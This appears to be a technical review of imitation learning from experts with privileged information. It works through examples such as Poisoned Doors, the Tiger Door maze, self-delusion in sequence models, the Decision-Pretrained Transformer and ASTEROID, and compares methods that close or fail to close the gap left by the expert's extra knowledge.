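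Warrington and colleagues tested a similar scene in the driving simulator CARLA in 2021. A child ran out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. The expert, a hand-written program, slowed down as it approached the truck if a child was behind it and otherwise drove at the speed limit. The trainee, which had only the view from a front camera, learned quickly but settled on a policy that often hit the child. A2D took longer to train but earned more reward and avoided collisions. The experiment recorded reward, progress along the route and collisions, but not the speed at which the trainee approached the truck. Averaging would produce such collisions, but so could braking too late once the child was in view.

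The expert in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* avoids the conflict between labels. Each scene with a pedestrian has a matching scene without one, and the expert approaches both in the same way. Until a pedestrian appears, the expert's actions don't depend on whether one is hidden there, so an imitator can copy the slow approach. The engineers had to write the slowing into the expert's rules, and the expert now loses the six seconds in the empty scenes too.

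## Choosing between doors

In the two-lane lake crossing, the imitator neither looked nor took the safe option. In a task with doors, the designer can include either of these actions without the other.

### Poisoned Doors

In Poisoned Doors, the task with a coded door mentioned earlier, which Weihs and colleagues built, an agent chooses one of N doors. The first door needs a code and always hides a reward of 1. The other doors open without a code. One of them, picked at random each episode, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a penalty of 2. Entering a wrong code earns 0.

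The informed expert always opens the door that hides the 2, so neither it nor the imitator ever chooses the coded door. The averaged policy opens each of the other N − 1 doors with equal probability. It finds the 2 with probability 1/(N − 1) and a penalty with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1), so its expected return is

2 · 1/(N − 1) − 2 · (N − 2)/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1).

This is 0 with three doors, −0.67 with four and −1.56 with ten, and approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. An agent that enters the right code earns 1 regardless of the number of doors. With four doors, the unavoidable loss is therefore 1 and the avoidable loss is 1.67.

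All of the avoidable loss comes from missing the safe option, not from failing to look, because no action reveals where the reward of 2 is. If the designer added an action that revealed the right door, an agent that knew the code would gain at most 1 from it, since that agent already earns 1 without looking. An agent without the coded door would gain up to 2.67.

A majority vote doesn't help, because opening the same uncoded door every time also averages −0.67. Averaging the expert's values would solve the problem. With the right code, the coded door scores 1 in every hidden state, while each of the other doors averages −0.67.

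The code is the same in every episode, so it is not part of the hidden state. A policy can learn it in training, but finding it is difficult.

The experiment had four doors and a ten-digit code. Each digit was 0, 1 or 2, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible codes. Imitation scored −0.59, slightly better than the calculated −0.67. One likely reason is that this score, like those for the dark crossings, estimates the best of ten random settings. The reward in a single episode has a standard deviation of about 1.9. If each setting's result were an average over 1,400 episodes, chance alone would make the best of ten about 0.08 higher than the true mean. An imitator would also score −0.59 if it still chose the coded door in one episode in nine and entered a wrong code.

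### Why later training on reward hardly helps

An obvious remedy is to start with imitation and then train the agent on reward. Weihs and colleagues tried this and several other combinations, and gave each about 300,000 training steps.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone (four versions) | −0.62 to −0.59 |
| Reward alone | 0 |
| Imitation first, then reward (three versions) | −0.50 to −0.17 |
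| Imitation and reward together, with fixed weights (two versions) | −0.64 and −0.59 |
| ADVISOR, which adapts the weights | 1 |
| Imitation first, then ADVISOR (two versions) | −0.13 and −0.10 |
| ADVISOR's weighting on recorded expert runs, plus reward | 0 |

An agent can score 0 by choosing the coded door and entering any wrong code. The agents trained only by reward learning presumably did this, since choosing one of the other doors loses 0.67 on average. The agents that began with imitation scored below 0.

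They had almost stopped trying the coded door, and reward learning can't discover that an action is better than expected unless the agent takes it. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the coded door, and suppose that it always enters a wrong code. Its average return is −0.67(1 − p), so the coded door earns 0.67(1 − p) more than its average. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that did better than average, the expected push towards the coded door is that advantage times p:

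0.67 · p(1 − p).

For an untrained agent that chooses evenly among four doors, p is 0.25 and the push is 0.125. If imitation has reduced p to 0.001, the push is about 0.0007, nearly 200 times weaker. Weihs and colleagues used a more complex method, but it also learns only from what the agent tries.

To earn more than 0, the agent also needs to enter the right code. With p at 0.001, it would make only about 300 attempts in 300,000 steps. If it entered random digits, it would have a 0.5% chance of ever entering the code correctly. An agent that kept choosing evenly among the doors would make about 21,000 attempts, if each took the full ten digits, and would have a 30% chance of at least one success. It would then have to learn from one success among thousands of failures. Weihs and colleagues conclude that finding a long code after imitation is practically impossible, and that reward training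 works strictly worse after imitation than without it.

ADVISOR scored 1, probably because it could learn the code from the expert, which labels every situation the agent reaches. Once the agent has chosen the coded door, the expert presumably advises entering the next digit of the code. That digit is the same in every episode, so ADVISOR's second copy of the policy can learn to predict it, and imitation gets a high weight. When the agent is choosing a door, the copy gives the expert's choice a probability of only one third. Even with α at its lowest setting, 4, the weight on imitation is then (1/3)⁴, or about 0.01, so the agent learns which door to choose almost entirely from reward.

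Two other results support this explanation. The version that imitated recorded expert runs scored 0, and those runs never include the coded door. The versions that began with ordinary imitation also failed, although they later used the same weighting as the successful one. By the time the weighting took effect, the agent rarely chose the coded door, so the expert had few chances to supply the code.

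### A missing look and misjudged stakes

In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) use two small payoff tables to distinguish the loss from not gathering information from another source of loss. In both tasks, each of two doors is equally likely to be the right one, and opening the wrong one earns 0.

The first task is the tiger problem with milder rewards: opening the right door earns 1 and listening subtracts 0.1. The imitator guesses and earns 0.5 on average, but it would earn 0.9 by listening first. All of this 0.4 difference comes from not listening, because no way of guessing earns more than 0.5 on average.

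In their second task, the agent can't listen before choosing a door. The left door earns 2 when it is correct, and the right door earns 1 when it is correct, so they average 1 and 0.5. The imitator still opens each door half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Always opening the left door would average 1. The imitator loses 0.25 even though the expert demonstrates both available actions, because the expert's labels don't show how much each door earns. Li and colleagues describe this as information lost when a reward objective is turned into a policy to copy.

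Their remedy trains the expert and the imitator together and resets the expert to the imitator's policy after every round. This can lead the imitator to take the size of the rewards into account, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose both begin by opening each door half the time, and the expert takes one small step of reward learning, multiplying each action's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and rescaling. When the left door is correct, the expert's probability of opening it rises to 55.0%. When the right door is correct, that probability falls only to 47.5%, because the reward behind the right door is smaller. The imitator learns the average, 51.2%, and the next round starts from there. Repeated rounds move it towards always opening the left door. If the expert were fully trained before being imitated, it would always open the correct door, and the imitator would be back at 50%.

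### The Tiger Door maze

In the tiger problem, an agent can listen without moving, and one perfectly accurate sound adds far more to its expected reward than the 1 point deducted for listening. In Warrington and colleagues' Tiger Door task, the agent must instead walk to the information. The task is a small maze with a goal in one place and a hazard in another, and the two swap places at random between episodes. Pressing a button in the maze makes the hazard visible.

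The rewards are the same as in the Frozen Lake test: −2 for each action, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard. The expert receives the positions of the goal and the hazard and walks straight to the goal without pressing the button. The trainee receives only an image, which doesn't show the hazard until the agent presses the button.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Informed expert | 6 |
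| Pressing the button, then walking to the goal | 2 |
| Imitator | −54 |

These returns fit a direct route of seven moves, which earns 20 − 14 = 6 if it ends at the goal and −100 − 14 = −114 if it ends at the hazard. An agent that guesses therefore averages −54, the same as the imitator. Knowing where the goal is would raise that average by 60, to 6. Going to the button first takes two extra moves, which lowers the return by 4, to 20 − 18 = 2. The unavoidable loss is therefore 4 and the avoidable loss is 56. All of the avoidable loss comes from not going to the button to find out where the goal is, whereas on Frozen Lake it came from not taking the safe option.

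*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes where imitation fails in this kind of maze. The student follows the teacher correctly until the corridor splits towards the two possible goals, because up to that point the teacher's directions are the same wherever the goal is. At the fork, the student turns either way with equal probability, so it reaches the goal in only half of the trials.

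A2D, which adjusts the expert to suit the trainee, learned to use the button. But Warrington and colleagues also found that its usual form failed in a version of the maze where the expert could reach the goal in one move, for a return of 18. A trainee guessing the direction would earn 18 half the time and −102 the other half, an average of −42. A2D should have valued the expert's move at −42, but it used the returns from individual runs, in which the expert knew where the goal was and earned 18. The expert therefore kept walking straight to the goal, and the resulting trainee earned −42.

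Training a separate estimate of each action's value, averaged over the cases the trainee could not tell apart, fixed the problem. With the goal one or two squares further away, A2D succeeded with or without this estimate. Warrington and colleagues consider the one-move maze unusual, but it is also the closest of their mazes to the original tiger problem.

### Matching an object across the room

Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, tested a task where the agent must look in one place and act in another. A small room on the left of a grid contains a ball or a key, and the agent has to reach the matching object on the right. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells and may start where it can't see the object on the left. The expert knows which object is correct and takes the shortest path to it.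 An uninformed agent should first go or turn left to see the object, remember it and then go right.

Each step carries a penalty of 0.05. The correct door presumably gives a reward of 5 and the wrong one a penalty of 5, although the paper's appendix reverses the signs. Guessing averages 0 before step penalties, so knowing the correct door raises the average reward by 5, which equals the penalty for 100 steps. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a detour to the left is worthwhile whenever it leaves enough time to reach the right-hand side.

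The averaged policy does not always guess in this task. If the object happens to be in view at the start, an imitator with a memory can learn which way the expert will go. If the object is in view at the start in a fraction v of episodes and the imitator guesses in the rest, it chooses correctly with probability v + (1 − v)/2, which is 60% for v = 0.2.

Nguyen and colleagues tested pure imitation using DAgger with a memory. They published its scores as learning curves averaged over four runs, without stating a final figure for this task. They report that their own method, COSIL, did better than pure imitation and learned to go left first to see the object, then right to its match.

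COSIL trains the agent on the task reward minus a penalty at each step for differing from the expert. The penalty is α times the divergence between the agent's policy and the expert's, and training adjusts α to keep the average divergence near a chosen target. Because the penalty counts towards the return, the agent can gain by reaching situations where it knows what the expert will do. Once it has seen the object on the left, it can follow the expert to the right with little further penalty. Ordinary imitation doesn't give this incentive, because it trains the agent to match the expert in whatever situation the agent is in.

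Switching from imitation to reward did poorly in all of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks. Performance often dropped suddenly when reward training began, and they conclude that reward learning often unlearns what imitation taught. The agents in Poisoned Doors had the opposite problem, because they couldn't unlearn the habit they got from imitation. A useful second phase would have to keep the expert's skill at reaching a chosen object but discard its way of choosing the object, and simply switching the loss does not distinguish between the two.

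Nguyen and colleagues call the avoidable loss the *optimality gap*. They argue that it is larger in the tasks where COSIL clearly beat ADVISOR, including object matching. In a grid crossing where the expert's route was also nearly the best for an agent with a limited view, plain behaviour cloning beat both methods.

The expert's guidance can also be worse than none. In another task from Nguyen and colleagues, a robot finger has to settle on the larger of two bumps, and the expert goes straight to it. When they added a penalty of 100 for settling on it without first visiting the smaller bump, learning from reward alone beat COSIL, and ADVISOR failed completely.

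In every task in the table, the agent's first choice of door or object ends the episode, so a wrong guess cannot inform a later one. The next case gives the agent repeated tries at three doors, which lets it use wrong guesses as evidence.

| Task | What the imitator cannot see | What the expert never shows | Imitator's average score | Best score without the expert's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
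| Poisoned Doors, four doors | Which door hides the 2 | The coded door | −0.59 (calculated: −0.67) | 1 |
| Two doors with listening | Which door is right | Listening | 0.5 (calculated) | 0.9 |
| Two doors with unequal rewards | Which door is right | Nothing: it uses both doors | 0.75 (calculated) | 1 |
| Tiger Door maze | Which place holds the goal | Pressing the button | −54 | 2 |
| Object matching | The object on the left, unless it starts in view | Going left to look | Published only as a curve | 5 minus the cost of the steps |

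## What changes when the imitator remembers its own guesses

Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and stays there while the agent opens doors one at a time until it finds the prize. The informed expert needs one try. An imitator without a memory picks a door at random every time, so each try succeeds with probability 1/3 and it needs 3 tries on average. An agent that never reopens an empty door is equally likely to need one, two or three tries, so it needs 2 on average.

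The expert never finds an empty door, so it never shows what to do after finding one. An imitator with a memory can still learn not to retry doors it has found empty, but this depends on whose histories it trains on.

### Which belief the average uses

The averaged policy weights each hidden state s by μ(s | h), its share among the training situations with history h. Suppose s stays fixed during an episode and starts with probability p(s). In the expert's own runs, a history of actions a₁, a₂, … and observations o₁, o₂, … occurs together with s in proportion to

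p(s) · Πᵢ πᴱ(aᵢ | s) · Πᵢ Pr(oᵢ | s, aᵢ).

The middle factor reflects the fact that the expert chose its actions knowing s. In the imitator's runs, this factor becomes Πᵢ π(aᵢ | hᵢ), where hᵢ is the history before action i. The imitator didn't know s, so the new factor is the same for every hidden state and cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves

μ(s | h) ∝ p(s) · Πᵢ Pr(oᵢ | s, aᵢ).

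Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) derive both formulas in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. An agent that chose its own actions should use the formula without the expert's factor. If it trains on the expert's recordings, it learns the formula that includes it, and treats its own past actions as evidence of the hidden state.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly predicts a prize after the expert opens box 1.

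When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In every recording where the expert opened box 1, the prize was inside, so the model becomes certain that the prize is there, even though the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. To fix it, they treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, a term from causal inference for setting a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The model then learns only from the effects of its action, because an intervention is not evidence about anything that came before it.

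If box 1 holds the frog, the recordings don't show what to do next, because this expert never opened a box with a frog in it. An imitator that has just found an empty door also has no example to follow. It might choose again at random or go back to the same door, depending on how the network happens to generalise.

When the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the recordings do include failures. Ortega and colleagues use five slot-machine arms. One pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. The table shows the chance it gives an arm after pulling it once.

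| Result of the pull | If it treats the pull as the expert's choice | If it treats the pull as its own guess |
|---|---|---|
| The arm paid | 82% | 43% |
| The arm did not pay | 33% | 8% |

An imitator that treats its own pull as the expert's becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed to pay. This happens because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, while the arm is only three times as likely to fail to pay when it is not. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for an imitator that updates this way, and three for one that treats its pulls as interventions. Two of the first three runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three of the others were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

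Swamy and colleagues varied both kinds of noise in a similar task with five arms, where each pull brings a report of "right" or "wrong" that is sometimes false. They calculated the two policies from the formulas above and ran them for 2,000 steps. The policy with the correct belief matched the expert wherever the reports were at all informative. The other policy matched the expert at some noise levels and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right in about one fifth of trials.

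Two ratios determine the boundary. Let R be the probability that the expert pulls an arm when that arm is correct, divided by the probability that it pulls the same arm when a particular other arm is correct. Let F be the probability that a report is true, divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the imitator is almost certain that a wrong arm is correct, and so pulls it as often as the expert would pull the right one. On average, its confidence in the wrong arm grows if R is greater than F and shrinks if R is less than F.

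The imitator's mistakes are harder to correct when the expert is better. If the expert errs 10% of the time, R is 0.9/0.025 = 36, so the reports must be true more than 97% of the time to correct the imitator. If the expert errs half the time, R is 4, and the reports need to be true more than 80% of the time. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that recorded demonstrations worked over a wider range of report noise when the expert was less accurate.

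Swamy and colleagues call this repetition *latching*, and list earlier reports of driving systems that repeated their own last steering, braking or acceleration command. Ortega and colleagues expect the same in language models. They imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The assistant agrees when the customer corrects it, but repeats the original claim when asked again. It treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu, as if someone who had read the menu had written it. They expect little harm where the other observations already reveal the hidden facts.

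### Training on the imitator's own histories

To learn the correct belief, the imitator has to train on histories it produced itself. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, in which the imitator acts and the expert provides the labels, as in DAgger.

DAgger was designed to handle situations missing from the recordings. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert knows more than the student, even a perfect student with unlimited recordings needs the expert's labels, because without them it learns to treat its own guesses as evidence of what the expert knows.

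Stored recordings can't replace an expert that is available during training. Suppose the agent opens door A in an episode where the recorded expert opened door B. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording might start with door A, but its hidden state is different because the prize was behind door A in that episode. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem and said it requires assumptions about the possible hidden facts.

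Swamy and colleagues compare the expert's average reward per step with the imitator's as the episode grows without limit. They prove that for on-policy imitation the difference is at most εH, where ε measures how badly the imitator still matches the expert late in the episode, in situations it reaches itself, and H bounds the total reward the expert would lose in recovering from a single mistake. If the history eventually reveals the hidden state, ε can fall to zero and the imitator can match the expert's average reward. For behaviour cloning, the bound adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones, and Swamy and colleagues construct problems where the gap is that large.

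The average reward over an endless episode doesn't depend on how long the imitator took to find out the hidden state. Suppose the imitator can keep collecting from the right door once it has found it. Its long-run average is the same whether it first wasted fifty tries or none, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer an agent that gathers information first.

The experiments used two simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed for the episode. One robot's imitator could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the other's imitator was told the target after 200 steps. Giving the imitator its last five steps of history lowered the return of behaviour cloning on average. With DAgger, the same history caused no sharp drop and eventually brought the imitator's actions closer to the expert's. The results come from four training runs per method.

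### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) obtain the correct belief without running the imitator during training. To make each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), they draw a task, such as a set of slot-machine arms with particular payouts. They record some interactions with it, which can be random, and add the best action for that task as the label. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to predict the label from the recorded interactions. On a new task, it starts with an empty record, acts on its own predictions and adds the results to the record.

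The interactions can come from any source that doesn't know the hidden state. Lee and colleagues call this condition *compliance*, and prove that all compliant sources that cover the same histories lead to the same trained policy. This is because action probabilities that don't depend on s cancel out of the belief, as shown above. When Lee and colleagues mixed in interactions from an expert that knew the hidden state, compliance failed and the trained policy behaved differently.

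A slightly modified DPT is provably equivalent to *posterior sampling* (also called Thompson sampling) if it fits its training data exactly and the data cover enough histories. Posterior sampling draws one hidden state from the belief and acts as if that state were the true one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained network as implicitly forming a belief over tasks, sampling one task and following the best policy for it. For a single decision, posterior sampling gives the same action probabilities as the averaged policy with the correct belief. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of a general scheme in which one algorithm produces the interactions and another supplies the labels.

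DPT explored well in tests where an agent learns about an option by trying it. On a slot-machine problem with five arms, it lost about as little reward as the standard algorithms designed for that problem. In Dark Room, an agent must find an invisible goal in a 10-by-10 grid and earns 1 for each step it spends on the goal. Given a record of random wandering that had earned 1.1 on average, DPT earned 61.5 on goals not in its training data. If the record included a visit to the goal, DPT walked straight to it.

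The need for coverage limits the method. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and random behaviour may seldom produce a useful one. If every door is many steps away, most random walks never reach one, so the record doesn't rule anything out.

### ASTEROID

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, use the student's own attempts instead of random ones. Their method, ASTEROID, starts with behaviour cloning. Round k then has four steps:

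1. The system draws a hidden state, and the student attempts the task k times under it.
2. The expert performs the task once under the same hidden state.
3. The system stores the student's attempts as context and the expert's actions as labels.
4. After many such draws, the student trains on all the data collected so far.

At the three doors, the initial student chooses at random. In the first round, it might open door A and find nothing. The expert then opens whichever of B and C has the prize, so contexts with a failure at A are labelled B and C equally often, and the student learns to choose between those two doors. In the second round, its attempts include failures at both A and B. These contexts are always labelled C, so the student learns to open C. Its chance of having found the prize is then 1/3 after one try, 2/3 after two and 1 after three. Without a memory, these chances would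 be 1/3, 5/9 and 19/27.

Gradually increasing the number of attempts keeps the student close to the histories it has already learned to handle. It also reduces the number of histories, because a student that never repeats a failed guess produces fewer. With ten possible locations, there are ten billion sequences of ten attempts, but only about 3.6 million visit each location once.

In DAgger, the expert labels each step the student takes, while ASTEROID trains the student on a complete new attempt by the expert. The difference matters when each guess takes many steps. If the goal is at one end of a corridor, DAgger's labels at every step are split between left and right, which produces the random walk of the lighthouse example. Poddar and colleagues found that DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning in such tasks. Swamy and colleagues had found on-policy labels to be better, but in their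 slot-machine task a guess takes only one step, so the student can't switch guesses halfway.

In ASTEROID, the earlier steps of the current attempt come from the expert during training. So when the student acts alone and its first step is to the left, it treats that step as a sign that the goal is on the left and keeps going. Ortega and colleagues describe this misreading, but within a single attempt it helps by making the student follow one guess to the end. The earlier attempts in the context are the student's own, so it interprets those correctly.

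#### The theorem

Poddar and colleagues prove that ASTEROID's student matches posterior sampling on the histories in its training data under three conditions. The policy that produces the context must not see the hidden state, and the student never sees it. The data must cover the histories that the current student reaches. The network must be able to represent posterior sampling, and training must fit it exactly.

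The analysis also allows for errors in training. Suppose the student differs from posterior sampling by ε on average, measured on its own histories, and each attempt has a return between 0 and 1. Over K attempts, the student's total return is then at most εK below that of posterior sampling. This bound needs a fourth condition, that a wrong guess affects only the return of the attempt in which it occurs.

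For a student trained on fixed histories, the corresponding bound grows with K², because its errors can compound as in behaviour cloning and reach kε in attempt k. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, these errors add up to 0.55, compared with 0.1 for ASTEROID. Both figures are upper limits, so training on fixed histories does not necessarily do worse in a given task.

#### The experiments

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments. These include grids with a hidden goal or a hidden key and door, navigation tasks for a moving point and a four-legged robot, mazes in which the agent sees a three-by-three block of cells, and a search for an object in a simulated house. In other tasks, a robot arm picks up a cube by touch, or uses its wrist camera to find a peg and then inserts the peg into a hole. Most results are averages over three training runs.

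They report about twice the return of other methods for the same amount of exploration, and about a hundredth of the training interactions that reinforcement learning needed. On a small five-by-five grid, reinforcement learning also found good search policies. In the hardest version of the cube task, where the robot senses only the forces on its fingers and remembers its previous actions, ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and behaviour cloning about 48%.

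Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model that wrote short control programs for the arm during the peg task. Using only the wrist camera, ASTEROID succeeded in about 78% of episodes and Claude in about 50%. They conclude that such models still lack the ability to explore using context. But even with full information, Claude succeeded in about 65% of episodes, compared with about 90% for the expert that ASTEROID learned from, so most of the gap between Claude and ASTEROID appears to come from handling the peg rather than searching for it.

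Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID on a real robot arm with the cameras turned off and a cube placed at random in an area of 10 by 2 centimetres. The arm had no sense of touch, only readings of its joint angles and gripper position. If the gripper closed completely, it had missed the cube. ASTEROID tried one place after another, while the behaviour-cloned policy tended to go astray after a failed grasp. They report a 40% higher success rate for ASTEROID, but each method had only ten trials, so the difference was at most four successes and could be due to chance.

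Poddar and colleagues' formal analysis covers repeated attempts under a fixed hidden state. The theorem doesn't directly apply to the robot tasks, because the student has a single episode and the expert takes over partway through it during training.

### A sign that names the door

In these tasks, the student learns by taking actions that the expert would also take, such as opening doors, walking to possible goals and closing the gripper on cubes. For each place the student tries, there is a hidden state in which the expert would go there too.

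Suppose a sign beside the three doors shows which one has the prize, and reading it counts as a tenth of a try. The best policy is to read the sign and then open the right door, for a total of 1.1 tries. The expert never reads the sign, wherever the prize is and whatever the student has done before. By the zero-probability argument, the imitator never reads it either, however many rounds of training it has, and it still needs 2 tries on average.

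| Number of doors | No memory | Remembering failures | Reading the sign first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 1.1 |

With three doors, the imitator without a memory has an avoidable loss of 1.9 tries, and remembering failed guesses reduces that loss by 1. With a hundred doors, remembering failed guesses removes about half of the avoidable loss, leaving 49.4 tries.

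DPT doesn't learn to read the sign either, even if its random interactions include reading it, because its labels are still the expert's actions.

Russo and Van Roy (2014) had already described this weakness of posterior sampling in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among K ordinary actions and one special one. One ordinary action, number θ, gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. The special action gives 1/(2θ), so a single use reveals θ. Its reward is never more than 0.5, so it is never the best action, and posterior sampling never takes it. Posterior sampling tries the ordinary actions one by one and loses (K − 1)/2 on average before it finds the right one, or 49.5 for K = 100. An agent that starts with the special action loses less than 1 in total, however large K is.

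Russo and Van Roy call this example somewhat contrived, but they give others closer to practice. In one, a shop shows a customer several products at a time without knowing which of n types the customer prefers. If it knew, it would show only that type, so posterior sampling guesses a type and fills the whole display with it. This tests one type at a time, while a display of m different types would find the right one about m times faster. An informed expert would never show a mixed display, so its imitator wouldn't either.

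*Information-directed sampling*, an alternative to posterior sampling, chooses actions to minimise the squared expected loss divided by the information gained about which action is best. In the example with K = 100, this ratio is about 0.2 for the special action and 17.5 for an ordinary one, so the method takes the special action first. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) says that such methods often lose less reward than posterior sampling, sometimes dramatically less. But to calculate the ratio, the agent needs to know the rewards and how informative each action is, and it can't learn either of these from the expert's choice of action.

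Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that posterior sampling is not the best possible way to explore, and that a student can't reduce its uncertainty when getting the necessary information requires doing things the expert doesn't do. They suggest training an additional policy on top of the student to find such information. The problem is milder in the example of three doors with a sign, because the student can still find the prize by trying doors, only more slowly. In Weihs and colleagues' dark crossings, ASTEROID's student would never press the light switch, because the expert never does.

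### When the first wrong guess is fatal

A memory of failures is useful only to an agent that survives them. Suppose that each wrong door ends the task with probability f. An agent without a memory then finds the prize with probability 1/(1 + 2f). An agent that remembers its failures finds it with probability

(1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)²)/3,

because it is equally likely to need one, two or three tries and has to survive each wrong one.

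| Chance that a wrong door ends the task | No memory | Remembering failures | Reading the sign first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 100% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Memory makes no difference when every wrong door is fatal, as in the single-choice tiger problem, because the agent never acts again after a failure. ASTEROID's student would still open a door at random there, with an average return of −45.

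In Swamy and colleagues' bound, H is the loss incurred in recovering from a mistake. If recovery is impossible, H grows with the length of the episode and the bound stops being useful. The fourth condition of Poddar and colleagues' theorem rules out wrong guesses that affect later attempts, and they warn that their student may explore unsafely.

An agent can learn even from a serious mistake if it gets another attempt under the same hidden state. Suppose the agent from the two-lane lake crosses ten times, the same lane is weak throughout, and the agent can start again from the shore after falling in. An imitator without a memory averages −51 per crossing, or −510 in total. One that learns from its first crossing averages −51 on that crossing and −2 on each of the other nine, for a total of −69. Prodding the ice before the first crossing would bring the total to −21, only 1 below the expert's.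 The imitator with a memory never prods, so it falls in on its first crossing half the time.

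## Whether the loss follows the expert's extra information

An imitator can fail for reasons unrelated to what its expert knew, such as a hard task, a network that is too weak, or training that stops too early. A good test of whether the expert's extra information causes the failure therefore varies that information, or how training uses it, and keeps as much else as possible the same.

### Experts that see slightly further

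Weihs and colleagues came closest to such a test with a two-dimensional lighthouse. The goal is in a random corner of a square grid. The student sees i cells in every direction, while the expert sees j cells and follows the best policy for that view. An expert with a short view can't see the goal at the start, so it has to search for it. Weihs and colleagues used odd values of i and j from 1 to 15, with j never smaller than i. For each pair they trained 25 students, ran each student for 200 episodes and recorded the average number of steps per episode.

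The researchers also tried to rule out other causes of failure. They encoded the student's observations so that even a linear model could represent every policy available to the student, so a weak network can't explain the failure. For each pair with j above i, they tried 100 learning rates and picked the one that made the student match its expert most closely. They then used the average of these rates for every training method, a choice that favoured imitation.

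When student and expert had the same view, the students were typically almost as fast as the best policy for that view. When the expert saw only a little further, the students became much slower. ADVISOR, which shifts from imitation to learning from reward where the expert is hard to predict, kept episodes short for every pairing of student and expert, so the students' limited view doesn't explain the slow episodes.

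The corridor version of the lighthouse shows why a little extra sight can do so much harm. Suppose the expert always checks the right-hand end first. The student copies it correctly until that end comes into the expert's view, N − j steps from the start. From then on, the expert's labels depend on something the student hasn't seen, and the student begins a random walk. It is j − i cells from the point where it would see the right-hand end itself, and 2N − i − j cells from the point where it would see the left-hand end. A random walk between two limits lasts, on average, the product of the two distances. The remaining journey averages N steps, so the total is

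(N − j) + (j − i)(2N − i − j) + N.

With N = 10 and a student that sees one cell each way, this is 19 steps if the expert also sees one cell. It rises by 16 steps to 35 if the expert sees two cells, and reaches 49 with three and 71 with five. It is 91 with nine cells, and a tenth adds no steps.

In the two-dimensional experiment, the damage did not grow steadily with the expert's view either. Performance tended to fall as j increased, but the pairs with the largest difference were not always the worst. Weihs and colleagues point out that these students acted for themselves during training, so the mix of training situations kept changing, whereas it was fixed in the corridor proof. Chance variation between training runs could also have reversed the order if, as in the corridor, a longer view makes little difference once the expert sees far enough.

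Agents did not always succeed even when they saw the same information as the expert. The table shows the percentage of the 25 runs that came within 5% of the best possible performance after 300,000 training steps.

| View of both student and expert | Student acts, expert labels | Control passes gradually from expert to student | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 3 | 72% | 56% | 100% |
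| 5 | 52% | 24% | 100% |
| 7 | 72% | 8% | 100% |
| 9 | 68% | 52% | 100% |
| 11 | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| 13 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Imitation can therefore fall short in this task even when the expert has no extra information. Weihs and colleagues suspect that learning from reward makes the ADVISOR agent explore early, which takes it to situations where the expert is easier to imitate. Only the additional loss at larger values of j can be evidence about the effect of the expert's extra information.

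### Finding a point and finding an object

Weihs and colleagues also trained agents in simulated homes, with a shortest-path planner as the expert. In point-goal navigation, the agent always knows the direction and distance of its goal. In object-goal navigation, it receives only the name of a kind of object, such as a baseball bat, and has to search for one. The table gives results in homes the agents had not seen in training.

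| Task | Measure | Reward learning | Imitation | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal | Success | 79.0% | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Point goal | Success weighted by path length | 54.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Object goal | Success | 31.6% | 13.6% | 29.9% |
| Object goal | Success weighted by path length | 13.1 | 9 | 14.1 |

If imitation does worse because the expert knows where the goal is, its success rate should drop more than reward learning's when the agent has to search. That happened on the object task, where imitation kept 18% of its success rate and reward learning kept 40%.

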